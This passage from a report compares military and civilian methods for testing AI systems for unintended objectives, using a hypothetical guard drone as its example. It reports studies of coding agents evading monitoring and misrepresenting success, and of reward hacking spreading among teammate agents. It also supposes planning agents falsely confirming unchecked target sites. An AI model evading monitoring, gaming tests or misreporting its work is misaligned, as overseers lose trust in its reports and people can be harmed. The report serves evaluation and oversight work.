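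Civilian monitoring after release is ahead of military monitoring in volume and openness. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Around 2% contained severe evasion of monitoring, and a similar share contained severe misrepresentation of success. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also keeps a public catalog, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, with 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and took steps to avoid detection.

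A fleet of 100 guard drones would complete 8,600 flights in 86 nights. If the drones lost radio contact without explanation on 2% of those flights, investigators would have 172 cases to compare, enough to notice that most of them happened behind the same hill.

### Assurance cases and safety cases

Both communities increasingly combine their evidence in an assurance case, a structured written argument that a system is acceptably safe and effective for a stated use. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends assurance cases for autonomous systems. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in the Pentagon's chief AI office, propose a fuller process in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*.

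Their process has three phases. Developers first describe the system and write down the claims they will have to support. They then test, correct and retest until the responsible people accept the argument. After fielding the system, they monitor it and reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes. The main claim is that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its "intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks".

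For the guard drone, the argument might divide that claim into four parts:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The drone recognizes intruders | Vision tests on photographs that the developers never saw |
| It stays within its height and area limits | Analysis and flight tests of the runtime monitor |
| It keeps intruders out of the buildings in tested conditions | Door-sensor counts from nights with soldiers as intruders |
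| It will keep doing so when conditions change | Tests that separate intruders from lights, gates and other features |

Evidence about objectives belongs under the last claim. A program without this evidence can still field the drone, but anyone who reads the argument can see that the evidence is missing, which is easy to overlook in a stack of separate test reports. Kapusta and colleagues make a similar point about security and safety teams, which may each approve a system while both miss a fault that crosses their areas.

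However, the format can't guarantee good claims. Kapusta and colleagues don't set an acceptable level of risk or prescribe particular tests, and they leave it to developers to establish how stakeholders will judge the argument. For example, if the developer defines the intended outcome as four interceptions a night, the ambushing drone satisfies it.

AI companies use the term safety case for much the same thing. AISI defines it as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context, and its early work focused on loss of control and autonomy. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases for its own models.

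The simplest civilian safety cases argue that a model is unable to cause a given harm. In 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a model can't carry out cyberattacks. This argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on the model's aims, but it fails once the model becomes capable, as the tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra show. The developer must then argue that the model won't attack or that other safeguards will stop it, and both arguments are harder to support.

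Armed forces can use inability arguments for longer because they can often limit the hardware. An unarmed drone can't shoot a delivery crew, whatever its objective. Kapusta and colleagues also give more attention to keeping the argument valid over time. They treat retraining as a common modification that needs its own procedure, and they make assurance conditional on the system staying within its scope. If the drone's scope excluded night deliveries, the first night delivery would call for a reassessment.

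### Which methods would work on a drone?

Methods that depend on language don't transfer. Testers can't interview the guard drone or read its written reasoning, and they can't warn it through instructions because its controller doesn't take any.

Auditing games transfer very well to military testing. Before testing the real drone, a separate team could train ten controllers and give four of them a wrong objective, such as following lights or avoiding recalls. The testers would examine all ten without knowing which were faulty. If they caught three of the four and wrongly flagged one of the other six, readers would have some idea of what the testers miss, which would make a later report of no faults in the real drone more informative than it is now. Ten controllers would give only rough figures, and planted objectives may be easier to find than accidental ones. But small controllers take little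 compute to train compared with language models, so a program could repeat the game.

Planted shortcuts need more adaptation. If testers add an exploit to the simulator after training, the frozen controller will probably ignore it, so the result shows little about the drone. They should instead plant the exploit before a training run, for instance by making one corner of the simulated base count each interception twice. If the trained copy stays in that corner and the developer's checks don't flag it, those checks probably wouldn't catch an accidental exploit either.

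Incident replays may be the easiest method to adopt, because a computer can exactly restore the numbers that make up a controller's situation. After the drone attacks a delivery crew, investigators could load the recorded moment into a simulator and change one condition at a time, such as the hour, the gate or the crew's clothing. If the attacks stop when the crew uses another gate but continue when the crew wears different clothes, the gate is the likelier trigger. AISI had to do this with a model that could comment on its own situation and might recognize the replay. Those difficulties don't arise with the drone, provided that the replay reproduces its sensor data accurately.

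Civilian evaluators could also learn from military testing by using more designed experiments and human opponents, and by stating the conditions that their results cover. The military separates buying a system from testing it, and a company could adapt this practice by having its alignment testers report to a manager who isn't responsible for the release date.

### Language models in military use

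Armed forces are now adopting the models that these evaluations cover. In July 2025 the Pentagon's chief AI office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Staff can use such models to summarize intelligence, draft plans or suggest courses of action, often without connecting them to a weapon.

It is less clear who tests these models for unintended aims. Developers test the general model before release, and the military program that adopts it is responsible for the finished system. But the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems leaves out decision aids that don't physically act, and its operational testing manual excludes generative AI. A language model that recommends targets to an officer can therefore fall outside the detailed procedures in both. Kapusta and colleagues' framework covers decision support and notes that programs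 may need to document how they will keep generative AI within bounds, but it doesn't assign anyone to do the testing. The methods that the White House ordered in June 2026 could fill this gap, though outsiders may never see them.

Civilian results are useful for choosing a model. Other things being equal, an armed force should prefer a model that cheats in 1% of Gray Swan's runs to one that cheats in 50%. But the military version may have different training, tools, instructions and safeguards, any of which can change its behavior. Huang and colleagues found that the type of task explained much more of the variation in cheating than the choice of model did. A low cheating rate on programming tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model won't cheat when drafting target lists, an open-ended job with few automatic checks.

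Working in teams can also change how often agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even when agents saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% still cheated. On new problems, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record.

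A headquarters might have one agent collect reports, another assess them and a third draft the target list. If the first marks an unchecked building as "confirmed" to meet a deadline and the others can see that this worked, a civilian test of a single agent could greatly underestimate how often the agents falsify entries. The program would have to delete the false entry and also restart the other agents without that record, because they would already have seen it.

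The most direct solution is to repeat the civilian tests on the military version. Testers could give the planning agents 300 realistic assignments with tight deadlines, each with a way to mark a site as confirmed without checking it. If the agents never did so, the upper limit on how often they falsely confirm a site would be about 1% for assignments of that kind. Testers would have to keep the scenarios private and look for signs that the agents had recognized they were being tested.

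Someone would also have to keep reading the transcripts after fielding. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because it had them, but a company normally can't see what its model does on a classified network. The armed force would need its own cleared reviewers and search tools, and would need to keep the records long enough to search them again when somebody discovers a new kind of fault.
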